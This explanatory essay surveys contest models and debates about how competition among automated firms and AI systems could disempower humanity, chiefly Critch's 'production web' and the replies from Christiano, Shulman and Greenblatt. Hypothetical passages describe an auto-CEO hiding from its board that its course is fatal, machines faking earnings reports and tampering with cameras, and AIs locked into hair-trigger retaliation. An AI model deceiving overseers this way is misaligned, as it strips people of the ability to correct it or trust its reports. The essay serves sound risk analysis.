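The model has two sides, which divide their resources between production and fighting. Production creates a joint income, all of which is open to capture, and each side's share depends on the ratio of their fighting efforts. The 100-unit contest has the same structure but simply adds the two sides' production together. Hirshleifer also allowed their production to be complementary, as when countries trade. In *The Paradox of Power*, a worked restatement of the model, Heley (2022) points out that when both sides fight more, their shares may stay the same while the income to be divided shrinks.

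The AI in the bloc example has little to lose by fighting. If it produced with its unit, it would add 1 to a pool that belonged almost entirely to people. By grabbing, it gets a tenth of what 90 human units produce. The human side has more to lose, since it would have kept most of what it gives up by fighting.

The effect grows with the size of the rival. Suppose the AI has 25 units and people have 75. In equilibrium, each side puts 25 units into grabbing. That leaves the AI with nothing to produce with, while people produce 50 units, which the two sides split equally. The AI ends with the 25 units it started with, while people fall from 75 units to 25, and from three quarters of the total to half. *Contest Models of War* derives the general result that if two sides fight equally well and the poorer one controls at least a quarter of the value of the prize, both get the same reward, however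 rich the other side is.

One side may be better at grabbing than the other. If each unit the AI spent on grabbing were as effective as four human units, an AI with a single unit could hold the bloc to about 66 instead of 81. The bloc would do best to spend about 16 units on grabbing, and the AI would get about 16.

### Which results depend on the form of the model

Equal players get equal shares by symmetry alone, so that would hold under almost any change to the formulas, but the size of the loss depends on the formulas chosen.

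The model has no property rights, because everything anyone produces goes into the common pool. If every player could keep half of what it produced and only the other half was open to grabbing, 100 independent players would each put 0.495 into grabbing, and the total would be 50.5 instead of 1. In general, if a fraction θ of production is open to grabbing, the total is 100 − 99θ. Laws today protect most of what people make, so the collapse to 1% describes a world where that protection has failed completely. Partial failure also lowers the total, by about one unit for each additional percentage point of production open to grabbing.

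Another assumption is that shares are proportional to grabbing. In the general formula, shares are proportional to grabbing raised to a power m, which measures how decisive a small advantage is. For 100 independent players, the total left is about 2 when m is one half and about 0.5 when m is 2. A more decisive contest is therefore worse for people who can't act together, though it is better for the bloc. With m at 2, the bloc needs to grab only 5.7 units and ends up with about 90.5. Once m reaches 4, the AI gets less from the contest than the one unit it started with. This agrees with Hirshleifer's finding that the richer side gains ground only when conflict is decisive enough.

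The constant pressure to fight comes from making shares depend on the *ratio* of efforts. In his 1989 paper, Hirshleifer showed that with Tullock's formula, neither peace nor one-sided surrender can be an equilibrium. If two players spend nothing and split the prize, the smallest effort by one of them raises its share from 50% to 100%. He proposed an alternative in which shares depend on the *difference* between efforts, so that a player who spends nothing still keeps something and a small effort brings a small gain. In one of his examples, two players compete for a prize worth 100 to each. Neither spends anything, and each gets 50. In another, the prize is worth 400 to one player and 100 to the other. The first spends about 66 and takes 93%, while the second spends nothing and keeps 7%.

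Hirshleifer thought the ratio formula suited fighting on an open battlefield with full information, while the difference formula suited places with refuges, poor information and victors who tire. Ewerhart later fully solved the difference version in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (2021). It has a unique equilibrium, which can be peace, submission, insurgency or war depending on the circumstances. It is hard to say which formula better describes competition between AI systems. If a rival could seize undefended computers or money within minutes, the competition would resemble the ratio case, since an undefended side would lose almost everything.

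The number of players also matters less when a contest consists of many battles. In a single round, two equal players use up only half of the prize. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a series of battles to use up almost all of it, and shows that some two-player contests meet the condition, including one that depends on consecutive wins. So people's losses could be large even if only a few large blocs were competing.

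### Growth that ends in permanent conflict

Players who meet repeatedly can often cooperate where strangers can't, because each can punish the others later for grabbing now. In *When Growth leads to Zero-sum Conflict*, Delgado-Vega and Lee (2024) found a setting where the threat of punishment doesn't sustain cooperation, even if the players are very patient.

Two agents own shares of a pie. In every period, each either adds a fixed amount to the pie or tries to take a fixed fraction of it from the other's share. If both try to take, their attempts cancel out, and the pie and the shares stay the same. Additions to the pie are permanent, and the agents value future periods as well as the present one. The main result is that growth eventually stops and the agents fight over their shares forever. Neither gains from the fighting, but an agent that stopped would lose part of its share.

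Suppose a contribution adds one unit to the pie and a successful grab moves 1/64 of it. An agent with half the pie gains half a unit by contributing. A successful grab gains it 1/64 of the pie, which is also half a unit when the pie is 32 units. So as the pie approaches that size, grabbing becomes the better choice for both agents, and growth stops.

The promise of future growth doesn't keep the agents cooperating for longer, however patient they are. A contribution adds the same amount whatever the size of the pie, but the gain from grabbing increases as the pie grows. At some size, that gain exceeds everything the agents could get from further growth. Both of them know this, so just before that point neither has any future cooperation to lose by grabbing. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier step, which leaves only the immediate gains to determine when they stop.

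The agent with the smaller share starts grabbing first, because it gets less of whatever it adds to the pie. Suppose the pie starts at 10.5 units, an AI owns 1/64 of it and people own the rest. The AI grabs from the first period. People keep contributing, since nearly all of the growth is theirs, and they lose 1/64 of the pie each period. After 26 periods, the pie has reached 36.5 units and the human share has fallen from 98% to 58%. People then start grabbing too, and both the pie and the shares stay constant from then on.

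In this example people's share collapses, but their amount doubles, from about 10 units to 21. Their loss is the growth that never happens. If both sides had contributed for those 26 periods, people would have had more than 61 units, and that amount would have kept growing. People's share can easily fall while their amount rises, so a measure of relative power would make this history look worse for them than it was, just as it made the 100-player contest look better than it was.

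The result depends on slow, steady growth. The agents can sustain growth indefinitely if each contribution enlarges the pie by a high enough percentage instead of a fixed amount, or if institutions make grabbing harder quickly enough as the pie grows. Delgado-Vega and Lee also considered fighting that destroys part of the pie. Growth still has a limit if the destruction is mild, although the pie may then rise and fall periodically. Severe destruction can remove the limit because each agent has more to fear from a breakdown. Their evidence from real cases is suggestive rather than conclusive. For instance, cigarette advertising mostly enlarged the market between 1914 and 1940, but by the 1960s firms were using it to take customers from one another.

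### Burning the cosmic commons

Christiano could treat the long-run total as nearly constant because it consists mostly of distant stars, which present decisions barely affect. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson had already described how competition might use up those stars' resources. He asked how colonists would behave after a wave of settlement had been spreading through space for a very long time.

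In Hanson's model, a colony ship, or "seed", lands at an "oasis" such as a star. The colony grows there for a while, then uses its resources to launch more seeds toward other oases. Many of these are lost on the way, to internal failures or to collisions with dust and cosmic rays. The colonists choose how long to grow before launching, how fast and how far to send the seeds, and how well to protect them. A probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light needs nearly five times as much kinetic energy as one travelling at 90%, though it is only a tenth faster.

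The colonists burn the growth at each oasis. Hanson's first result is that a colony at the front of the wave founds just one new colony on average, however many seeds it sends out. If a colony can produce a million seeds, it sends them so fast and so far that all but one are lost. The colonists will also give up many seeds for better protection. If each unit of distance carries the same risk, they value a trillion plain seeds no more than a million seeds that penetrate twice as well.

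Selection pushes the front to the highest speed that colonists can sustain without dying out. Suppose the colonists at the front could keep up with the wave and still multiply, with each oasis producing two successful colonies. Some of them could then give up part of that surplus to travel slightly faster or leave slightly sooner. Their descendants would pull ahead, take the next oases, and become the new front. This can continue until no surplus is left.

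A colony that preferred to slow down and enjoy its star could, but it would fall behind, and the front would consist of descendants of colonies that hadn't slowed down. In *The Great Filter*, an essay on the apparent absence of alien life, Hanson wrote that colonists who "travel too slow, linger too long, or choose not to replicate" become outnumbered. As with the evolutionarily stable strategy in the 100-player contest, the process favors doing better than one's neighbors, however much is wasted and even if nobody at the front wants the waste.

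Hanson's model also applies to most of the colonists behind the front. If they keep their ancestors' preferences, they try to catch up with the wave instead of enjoying what they have won and building stable, long-lasting civilisations, even though most of the colonised universe eventually lies far behind the front.

Several assumptions produce this result. Nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed oases, so each goes to whoever arrives first. Hanson thought such rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. Colonists have varied or changeable values, and each colony can act on its own. The process has run long enough for selection to take full effect. Technology no longer improves, and in the main version of the model, all oases are alike and defending them takes no resources.

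"Burning" also overstates how much is lost. Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists in a hurry want resources that support fast growth, and they ignore projects with slow returns, such as collecting most of a star's light or extracting much of its mass. Hanson was partly trying to explain why astronomers see so much unused starlight and matter, and suggested that a wave might have passed through our region long ago. If so, a later, slower civilisation could still use much of what remained. Hanson says the most serious omission from the analysis may be slower waves of colonists with different preferences.

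Wei Dai raised a related objection on a mailing list in March 1998, a few months before the date on the paper. Dai asked whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between regions, so that each region might concentrate its resources there and leave its interior relatively untouched. Hanson doubted the interior would stay untouched for very long, but said someone would have to work out a model to find out.

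Later work on space settlement questions the many short hops in Hanson's model. *Space races* points out that these hops give evolutionary pressure many generations to act on. It considers long-range settlement instead, which uses limited resources and has few generations, so internal competition might lead to different strategies. A forum post, *Relativistic Colonization*, describes an extreme version, in which a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. If most journeys started from one place, selection would have much less time to work. The original senders could still race one another, but they would be close enough to negotiate before they launched.

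Hanson (2008) later framed the question similarly, arguing that the mix of restrained and rapacious colonists depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behavior during a crucial era. Biological creatures coordinate within a body or a tribe but compete on larger scales, and this uncoordinated competition makes their behavior predictable from selection. Colonists who could bind their descendants to an agreement before setting out would be more like the human bloc, which gave up some of its share to save most of the total.

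## Automated firms that outcompete their owners' interests: the 2021 "production web" debate

The same kind of pressure could act on companies on Earth long before anyone settles another star. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch told several versions of a story in which competing firms automate, everyone gets richer for a while, and humanity then dies out without any single person or machine causing it. He called the network of automated firms the "production web". Christiano and two other researchers, Vanessa Kosoy and Carl Shulman, wrote long replies disagreeing with Critch about whether this could happen if each firm's AI were aligned with the firm's owners.

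### How the firms get away from their owners

The story begins when companies sell management assistant software that studies a firm's cash flow, workflows and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all their work, and in some firms it replaces the chief executive. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, which pushes every firm to automate.

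The most automated firms negotiate and deliver faster than the rest, so they trade more and more with one another. Firms in materials, construction, real estate and utilities, along with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, come to supply all of one another's needs. One firm develops a version of the software that can do engineering work, including upgrading the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these firms, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

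In the production web scenario, goods become very cheap, so most people are pleased. Human-run banks are too slow for the firms, which switch to digital currencies that regulators can't easily trace. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". The low prices also make it hard to bring an antitrust case, because these cases depend mainly on showing harm to consumers. By the time people agree that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them. Production then gradually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

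An investor who owned 1% of the production web at the start could still own 1% of it on paper when people ran out of breathable air.

In a second version, engineers automate their own jobs before managers automate theirs. In a third, the banks automate too and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Critch thinks these details don't change the ending because competitive pressure to produce drives every version. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue whichever people or machines carry out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example, since it keeps going if one member wanders off or someone else takes the lead.

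A later reviewer thought the post exaggerated the pressure, because big firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may turn against an automated company. These frictions would delay the outcome, but the reviewer expected that more work on the scenarios could address most of them.

Critch explained in the comments why owners put up with all this, which the original story leaves out. At first, the automated chief executive, or "auto-CEO", meets regularly with the board, which corrects its course. These meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer of them. The auto-CEO may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead because "done is better than perfect". Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but nobody manages to arrange it, and antitrust law doesn't help. Each board approves every step,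 given what its competitors are doing, even though none of them would have chosen the result.

### Would aligned firms hand over the proceeds?

Christiano could not see how the shareholders came to lose everything. His reasoning was the strategy-stealing argument applied to companies. A firm aligned with its shareholders would also automate fully, join the same trading networks and produce about as efficiently as any other firm. Competition forces it to produce and reinvest, but doesn't determine what its owners eventually do with the returns.

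He asked why aligned systems wouldn't work as hard to secure oxygen, if it ran short, as they did to secure electricity for the factories, and why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to its worried board what was happening. He also noted that people who trade with one another are under the same pressure to produce, and that most of what they make still ends up as things people want. He concluded, as Kosoy had, that the story is dangerous only to the extent that its AI systems are misaligned.

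Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. He expected research to bring systems closer to what their users want but not to make them perfect, and he thought it unsafe to treat nearly perfect alignment as perfect because small shortfalls can compound. For example, 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. Each decision by his auto-CEO satisfies the board, given the competition, but the company as a whole slowly becomes less aligned with human values.

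Christiano accepted that alignment comes in degrees, but he thought this system was very misaligned. It would keep its owner satisfied from day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants, and he saw this as a standard example of what alignment research tries to prevent. The multiplication is also less worrying than it looks, because it assumes that errors accumulate uncorrected. A system that was trying to help would look for its own errors and report them.

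Who is right depends on what the auto-CEO knows and what it tells its board. If it can foresee that its course will kill the owners and carries on without telling them, then it isn't trying to do what they want, and Christiano is right. This seems to be the case in the original story, where the board members are bewildered. But if the auto-CEO clearly warns the board, and the board tells it to continue because the other firms won't stop, then the system is intent-aligned and the failure is one of coordination between the boards.

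Failures of this second kind are possible, as in the 100-player contest. Christiano named insecure property rights and war between blocs as the most obvious ways for competition to do harm, and he agreed that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining. He later wrote that AI progress brings many existential risks besides misalignment, but that intent alignment would be enough to prevent the production web.

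Another commenter questioned whether firms serve their shareholders even today. A firm can raise its share price by poisoning the region where a shareholder lives. It can also gain by ruining a competitor, although many investors own stock in both companies. An AI that aimed to raise the share price would harm shareholders in the same ways. An AI that served all of a shareholder's interests would oppose the poisoning, but it would still have to persuade the other owners.

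### What it costs to spend money on people

Critch also worried that organisations with no plan except to acquire more resources would outcompete those that care about something else, such as people having good relationships with their children. Christiano thought this would happen "very, very slowly". If the average saver keeps 99% and he keeps only 95%, he wrote, his share of the world will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

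He didn't show the calculation, and the answer depends on how saving leads to growth. One possibility is that everyone sets aside a fraction of all their resources once per doubling of the economy. Growing 10,000-fold takes about 13.3 doublings, so

share left = (0.95 / 0.99)^13.3 ≈ 58% of its starting value

Alternatively, people save a fraction of their income, and their wealth grows at a rate proportional to their saving. In that case,

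share left = 10,000^(0.95 / 0.99) / 10,000 ≈ 69% of its starting value

So "about half" slightly overstates the loss. "Slowly" means slowly relative to economic growth rather than calendar time. At 3% a year, an economy takes about 310 years to grow 10,000-fold, but if automation made it double every year, it would take just over 13 years.

The second formula gives the following results for other savers, if the average stays at 99%.

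| Saving rate | Share left | Growth in amount |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100% | 10,000-fold |
| 95% | 69% | 6,900-fold |
| 90% | 43% | 4,300-fold |
| 50% | 1% | 100-fold |
| 25% | 0.1% | 10-fold |

The 95% saver gives up very little for a much better life. This saver spends 5% of income while others spend 1%, so even after their share has shrunk, they spend over three times as much as someone who began with the same wealth and saved 99%. People who save 25%, which Christiano gave as the present global rate, lose practically all of their share, although their wealth still grows tenfold. He expected far less consumption than theirs to be enough to keep people safe and maintain their quality of life. He added that taxes usually move more than this from high savers to low savers, and that wars take people's property much faster than differences in saving reduce their share.

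Critch accepted that the long-run cost of supporting people is tiny, so the calculation is a good answer to the fear that single-minded accumulators will quickly own everything. But it measures the share people lose in an economy that keeps growing and whose output they can still use. Critch's story ends with the loss of the total, and even a saver whose wealth has grown 6,900-fold has nothing if there is no air to breathe.

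Christiano considered whether keeping the environment fit for people might become very expensive relative to the economy, and he found no version of this idea plausible. He would clearly be right if the cost stayed fixed, since 1% of today's output would be only a millionth of an output 10,000 times as large. But the cost would probably rise with the amount of industry doing the damage, and someone would still have to pay it, even if it were small.

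Suppose it costs an owner $1 to prevent some pollution, and preventing it is worth $10 to the owners as a group. With a hundred equal owners, whoever pays the $1 gets back only $0.10, so none pays, though each would be better off if all did. With five, whoever pays gets back $2, so each has reason to pay without any agreement. Christiano's figures show that people could easily afford to protect what they need. Whether they would do so, which was Critch's concern from the start, depends on how many owners there are and whether they can make a deal.

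Critch also suggested a way for production-minded organisations to win a larger share. In his scenario, two countries want to preserve human values, but a subculture in one of them cares more about efficient business. The subculture's firms make that country stronger, so the other country lets a similar subculture grow to keep up. The two subcultures then cooperate with each other better than the countries do, and eventually overwhelm both countries.

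Christiano asked for a concrete example of this cooperation. If American and Chinese firms both make widgets, an American firm that gives its methods to the Chinese firms will do worse than one that sells them, so competition will eliminate the firm that gives them away. Critch answered that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained by it. That is true, but it doesn't explain why two widget makers would find such deals easier than two governments would, so Christiano had the stronger argument on this point. Critch then planned another post to clear up the confusions in the thread.

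### Could aligned AIs do the bargaining?

In the fastest version of Critch's story, three automated organisations are covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. They foresee a conflict and agree to divide the planet, and the space above it, into three sectors. The machines are skilled enough at bargaining to reach this agreement, but they fail to protect people because none of them is bargaining on people's behalf.

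Kosoy argued that once an AI reliably works for its user, the user can ask it to design systems that cooperate with other people's systems. The AIs would also have a reason to make themselves more cooperative if they saw even a small chance that others were doing the same, because cooperative AIs can make profitable deals with one another. Researchers who solved alignment between one AI and one user might then get cooperation with little extra work. Kosoy considered this plausible but not established, and wanted more research on it. Kosoy also granted that AIs aligned with different users might end up in a tragedy of the commons, like herders who overgraze a shared pasture.

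Another commenter applied the idea to the story, predicting that several auto-CEOs would independently see the danger, explain it to their boards and propose a scheme for slowing down. When they approached the other companies, they would find many already working on schemes of their own.

When Christiano asked a similar question, Critch answered that by then the boards would have told their auto-CEOs to move too fast for such conversations. This is a weak reply if the systems foresee a catastrophe, since one urgent warning takes very little time. The objection is more serious if competition does its damage before AI systems become good negotiators. Shulman doubted that technical research on how AIs interact would help much, because smart aligned systems could do that research themselves. But he thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, between the humans developing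 AI. Aligned advisers who arrive after that stage would be too late to negotiate solutions to those problems.

Another comment described how nearly aligned systems might fail even if they were highly skilled. In its example, two AIs give 90% of their weight to human values and 10% to controlling resources. Both have been trained to play a Nash equilibrium, and the only equilibrium is an all-out competition that makes the Earth uninhabitable. The commenter then objected that an AI that chose its actions by asking what people would approve of would refuse to play that equilibrium, and that systems that were bad at bargaining would probably also be bad at acquiring resources.

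Christiano's premise that parties eventually reach efficient bargains is more believable if each party has a brilliant and honest negotiator, but the parties must still trust one another to keep their promises.

### A handful of powers that can say no

Shulman focused on governments. In 2021, annual output was over $20 trillion in the United States, over $40 trillion including its NATO allies and Japan, and over $14 trillion in China. Computing and AI were even more concentrated. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons.

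If government leaders had AI advisers that didn't lie to them, the advisers would report that unregulated competition was going to kill everyone, including the leaders. Each government could stop companies in its own territory, and a handful of governments could together force a slowdown elsewhere. Shulman argued that these governments are few enough to negotiate and rich enough to give up a lot for safety while staying ahead of smaller competitors. Avoiding their own deaths would also motivate leaders much more than cutting carbon emissions for the world's benefit does. Shulman's main reservation was that AI might let small firms or countries match the great powers before the great powers could stop them.

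This argument deals with the total more directly than the savings example does. In the pollution example, a few large owners paid for protection that a hundred small owners would not. But large players don't always restrain themselves, and in the contest even two equal players use up half of the total if they can't agree on a truce. Shulman's argument therefore still depends on the powers making a deal. The advisers only ensure that the powers know what will happen if they don't.

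Critch asked how confident Shulman was and gave his own estimates. He put at least a 10% chance on two or more cultures gradually giving up control over their technology and its safety until humanity died out against its will, and at most about a 3% chance on a single system taking over the world. He had lowered both estimates over the previous three years, partly because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes.

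Shulman didn't offer a percentage in return. Shulman thought the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks even if both had aligned advisers, but probably wouldn't. That is compatible with a 10% chance, so the two were closer on the forecast than their tone suggests. They disagreed about the cause of the risk. Shulman thought reasonably good alignment would remove most of it, and that stories about competing corporate boards depended on an extreme failure of alignment.

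A commenter then offered a case in which the leaders aren't reckless and the AI isn't badly misaligned. It adapts another of Critch's stories, in which two countries build systems that detect attacks and retaliate automatically, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In the commenter's version, leaders hand most military decisions to AI systems that are honestly trying to help but are not very good at bargaining with an enemy. The systems commit themselves to retaliate on a hair trigger, tell the leaders, and persuade them in good faith that this is the best strategy. Something sets off the commitments, and the war moves too fast for anyone to intervene.

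Shulman found it hard to believe that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. He argued that an AI powerful enough for the job should also be able to forecast the danger and warn people. The commenter replied that leaders might see an AI outperform people in many fields and wrongly assume it was equally good in this one. Competition could also cut testing short, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. The commenter added that if leaders did judge their systems correctly, it might be because researchers had already worked out how to test AIs for cooperation.

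Most of the earlier replies don't answer this objection, because the AIs in it are intent-aligned. They warn nobody because they don't realize they are mistaken. Shulman's answer works only if AI systems learn to forecast wars before governments let them fight one. That seems likely if AI progresses evenly across skills, but alignment doesn't guarantee it.

### Later positions

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published a similar story in which the cause was misalignment. Each machine looks for plans that people will approve of in hindsight, so the machines produce false earnings reports and tamper with cameras to make everything look fine. The story has no machines that try to help people but fail because of the other machines. Rohin Shah thought, and Critch agreed, that both stories needed poor coordination as well as misaligned AI, and that fixing either problem would make both stories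 implausible.

Critch's account of the danger had changed by October 2024. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) gave a 35% chance that people would lose control of one of the first artificial general intelligence systems and die out as a result. He gave an additional 50% chance to what he called industrial dehumanization, in which automated industries grow until they can sustain an economy without people, and pollution, resource depletion or war then kills everyone, most likely in the 2040s. These figures may be out of date, but the evidence for that is second-hand. StationLM's *Alignment with Awakening*, a summary of a podcast interview with another researcher, reports that Critch's estimated chance of doom fell from 70-something percent to under 50%.

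Christiano has also become more worried. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He emphasised the same kind of failure in 2021, so he isn't conceding anything to Critch about competition between aligned firms. That question came up again in 2025, in a dispute over whether people could gradually lose their influence without any AI rebelling.

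In the 2024 post, Critch expected between 1% and 10% of people to accept human extinction, and to gain power as the economy moved away from serving humans. His earlier argument had relied on boards that all wanted to stop. He called the attitude of these people successionism, the acceptance of machines as humanity's successors. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he estimated that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, already felt this way. He proposed building up industries that serve people rather than machines, especially healthcare, so that businesses with money and political influence would have a stake in keeping humans alive.

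This version answers Christiano's objection about alignment, because the AIs can perfectly obey owners who don't mind if everyone dies. But it is no longer a bargaining failure, since some of the parties get what they want. A commenter pointed out that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction. The commenter thought the harder part would be getting these people to agree that extinction was coming and to agree on a response, and that AI could help with both.

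The successionists would therefore have to become much richer or more powerful than they are now, and the savings model gives an idea of how much growth that might take. If they started with 10% of all wealth and saved 99%, while everyone else saved 95%, their wealth would have to grow about 4 × 10²³-fold before they owned half of all wealth. If everyone else saved only 25%, a 19-fold increase would be enough.

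## An industrialised Earth in which people keep their share

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient" to keep humanity in charge of its future. Economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because they depend on human labor and thought. For example, a government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep those citizens healthy. If AI replaces the workers, that reason disappears, and competition favors the firms and states that spend least on people.

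Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe form of this loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, but their share falls as AI systems command a growing part of the economy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose their influence over civilisation. In absolute disempowerment, the amount people get falls too, until they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy.

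Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that either would happen to everyone if alignment were solved at little extra cost. People own capital, and aligned AI would make expert representation cheap enough for every owner. The strategy-stealing assumption could then hold, and people who saved would keep about the share they started with. Greenblatt thought this might work even without coordination, once everyone had a vastly superhuman representative and protection against weapons such as engineered pathogens.

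### Would the owners keep up?

Owners may lose their share when technology changes what is worth owning. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares people in an AI economy to landed aristocrats at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats held most of the capital and controlled politics, yet within one or two centuries they were minor players. Wealth moved from land to factories and railways, and newcomers captured most of the growth. An aristocrat who tried to buy a share of the whole economy would have missed much of this growth, because it happened in firms too new for outsiders to buy into.

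One reader replied that strong, competitive alignment would remove the parallel. If aristocrats with 60% of the capital had also had 60% of all industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them, they would have owned much of the new industry. This answer works well for humanity as a whole, but it doesn't protect every owner. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell points out that the sultan of Oman can invest directly in a private AI company, while an American with an ordinary retirement account can't. If the best returns stay private, most people's share can shrink even if humanity's total share stays the same.

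*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, also predicts concentration. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the humans who own capital. If they do earn wages, cheap copies may push those wages down to subsistence, and governments can tax whatever is left. The notes estimate that all humans losing power even if alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

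In another commenter's simple model, two teams of humans and AIs compete, and whichever has more power at the end of the week survives. Team A tells its AI to maximise the team's power. Team B does the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. The commenter expected Team A to win, but with its humans no longer in control.

Greenblatt answered that an aligned AI could compete for B as hard as A's AI does, use a tiny fraction of its resources to keep people alive, and let them decide later how to use the rest. B would then win almost half the time. The odds are worse if B still has to solve alignment. Suppose B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, and it pauses for one month to work on alignment. It wins the race only if it started more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time. If the pause has a 50% chance of solving alignment,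 B wins with an aligned AI in one case out of six. So the argument that people keep their share is much stronger if alignment already takes little effort when the race begins.

### Boiling the oceans

Greenblatt still expected some destructive competition. By default, industry powered by nuclear fusion would boil the oceans soon after very powerful AI arrived, and anyone who stayed out of that industry might fall far behind. Most of the biosphere would be destroyed, and power might be extremely unequal. But Greenblatt thought that protecting people through this period would take fairly few resources, especially if they were willing to become emulated minds, working copies of their minds that run on a computer. People would survive and keep control through their AI representatives, so none of this seemed likely to be literally "existential".

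The oceans are in danger because nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, explain that fusion adds heat that was not already part of the flow from the sun. Earth must get hotter to radiate it into space, and a planet's radiation rises with the fourth power of its temperature. In their model,

added heat = absorbed sunlight × ((T / T₀)⁴ − 1)

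Earth radiates as much energy as it absorbs from the sun when its temperature is about 255 K. It absorbs roughly 3.8 million exajoules of sunlight a year, while people use 633 exajoules. Raising Earth's temperature by ten degrees would take about a thousand times today's energy use, and raising it to 373 K, the boiling point of water, would take about 22,000 times. The deuterium in seawater would last for about a million years at the higher rate, so fuel would not run out first.

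The time this takes depends on how fast energy use grows.

| Growth of energy use | Years to ten degrees of warming | Years to boiling point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 690 | 1,000 |
| 3% a year | 230 | 330 |
| 15% a year | 46 | 67 |
| Doubling every year | 10 | 14 |

Balbi and Lingam (2024) also found in *Waste Heat and Habitability* that growth in energy use of about 1% a year makes an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. The 15% row uses the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand, which is still a small part of all energy use. The last row would require something like the robots in *The Industrial Explosion*, which build more robots and might double in number in about a year.

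Greenblatt guessed that boiling the oceans would speed up growth by much less than a year, depending on how soon industry could move into space. But if industry doubles every year, a group that falls half a year behind an equal rival is 71% as large as that rival, and its share of their combined industry drops from 50% to 41%. If both groups hold back, each loses half a year and keeps its 50%. They would give up very little by agreeing to spare the oceans, but each has a strong reason not to hold back alone.

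### A loss outside everyone's share

Suppose a hundred owners each start with one unit of wealth. If they all industrialise the Earth, each ends up with 10 units. If they all leave it alone and build in space, each ends up with 9. Every owner would pay 3 units to keep a living planet.

| | Each owner's share | Total wealth | Each owner's wealth | Value to each owner, with the living planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
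| All build on Earth | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| All hold back | 1% | 900 | 9 | 12 |

Anyone who alone holds back from building loses a unit and saves almost none of the planet, so without an agreement everyone builds. In the earlier contest, the total fell, so multiplying it by each player's share showed the loss. Here, building on Earth leaves every share unchanged and increases the total, so everyone gets a larger amount but is still worse off.

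The strategy-stealing assumption is satisfied in both rows of the table. It is about flexible influence, and nobody can hold a living ocean in reserve and decide later what to use it for, so the total leaves out the planet. If the total included the planet at the price its owners would pay, it would fall from 1,200 to 1,000 when they all built, as in the contest.

Suppose one of the hundred owners is an AI that doesn't care about oceans. It prefers 10 units to 9, but the other 99 owners could make up the difference by giving it about 0.01 units each. Their combined share would fall from 99% to 98.9%, but each of them would be almost 2 units better off than if everyone had built. Someone would still have to organise the deal.

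Deaths may not reduce humanity's share either. Greenblatt considered it "pretty plausible" that conflict would kill more than half of all people during the transition. If the survivors inherited everything, humanity would keep its share, and the average survivor would be about twice as rich. Uploading raises a similar problem. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that, at worst, people could wait as uploads or in a bunker while fierce competition went on, then take control of what their AIs had won. Someone who believes that an upload is only a copy would say that the original person had died and left the copy an inheritance.

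### The cost of coordinating

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and coauthor of *Gradual Disempowerment*, accepted that solving alignment might be enough. Duvenaud thought the main question was how much it would cost to coordinate to avoid such a trap. If the cost is low, people might be fine, but if it is high, they might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open". In the example with a hundred owners, an agreement is worth 2 units to each owner. They should make it if negotiation, inspection and enforcement cost each owner less than that. If the cost is higher, even well-advised owners will give up the oceans.

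Greenblatt doubted that people would still be failing to coordinate by the time industry was literally boiling the oceans. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues, much as Shulman did in 2021, that only a few powers would have to agree. It adds that rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can sustain cooperation.

However, waiting for obvious damage would leave little time. If energy use doubles every year, Earth goes from ten degrees of warming to the boiling point in less than four and a half years, and much of the biosphere might be gone before the oceans are close to boiling. People would have to reach an agreement earlier, while most of the harm was still only predicted.

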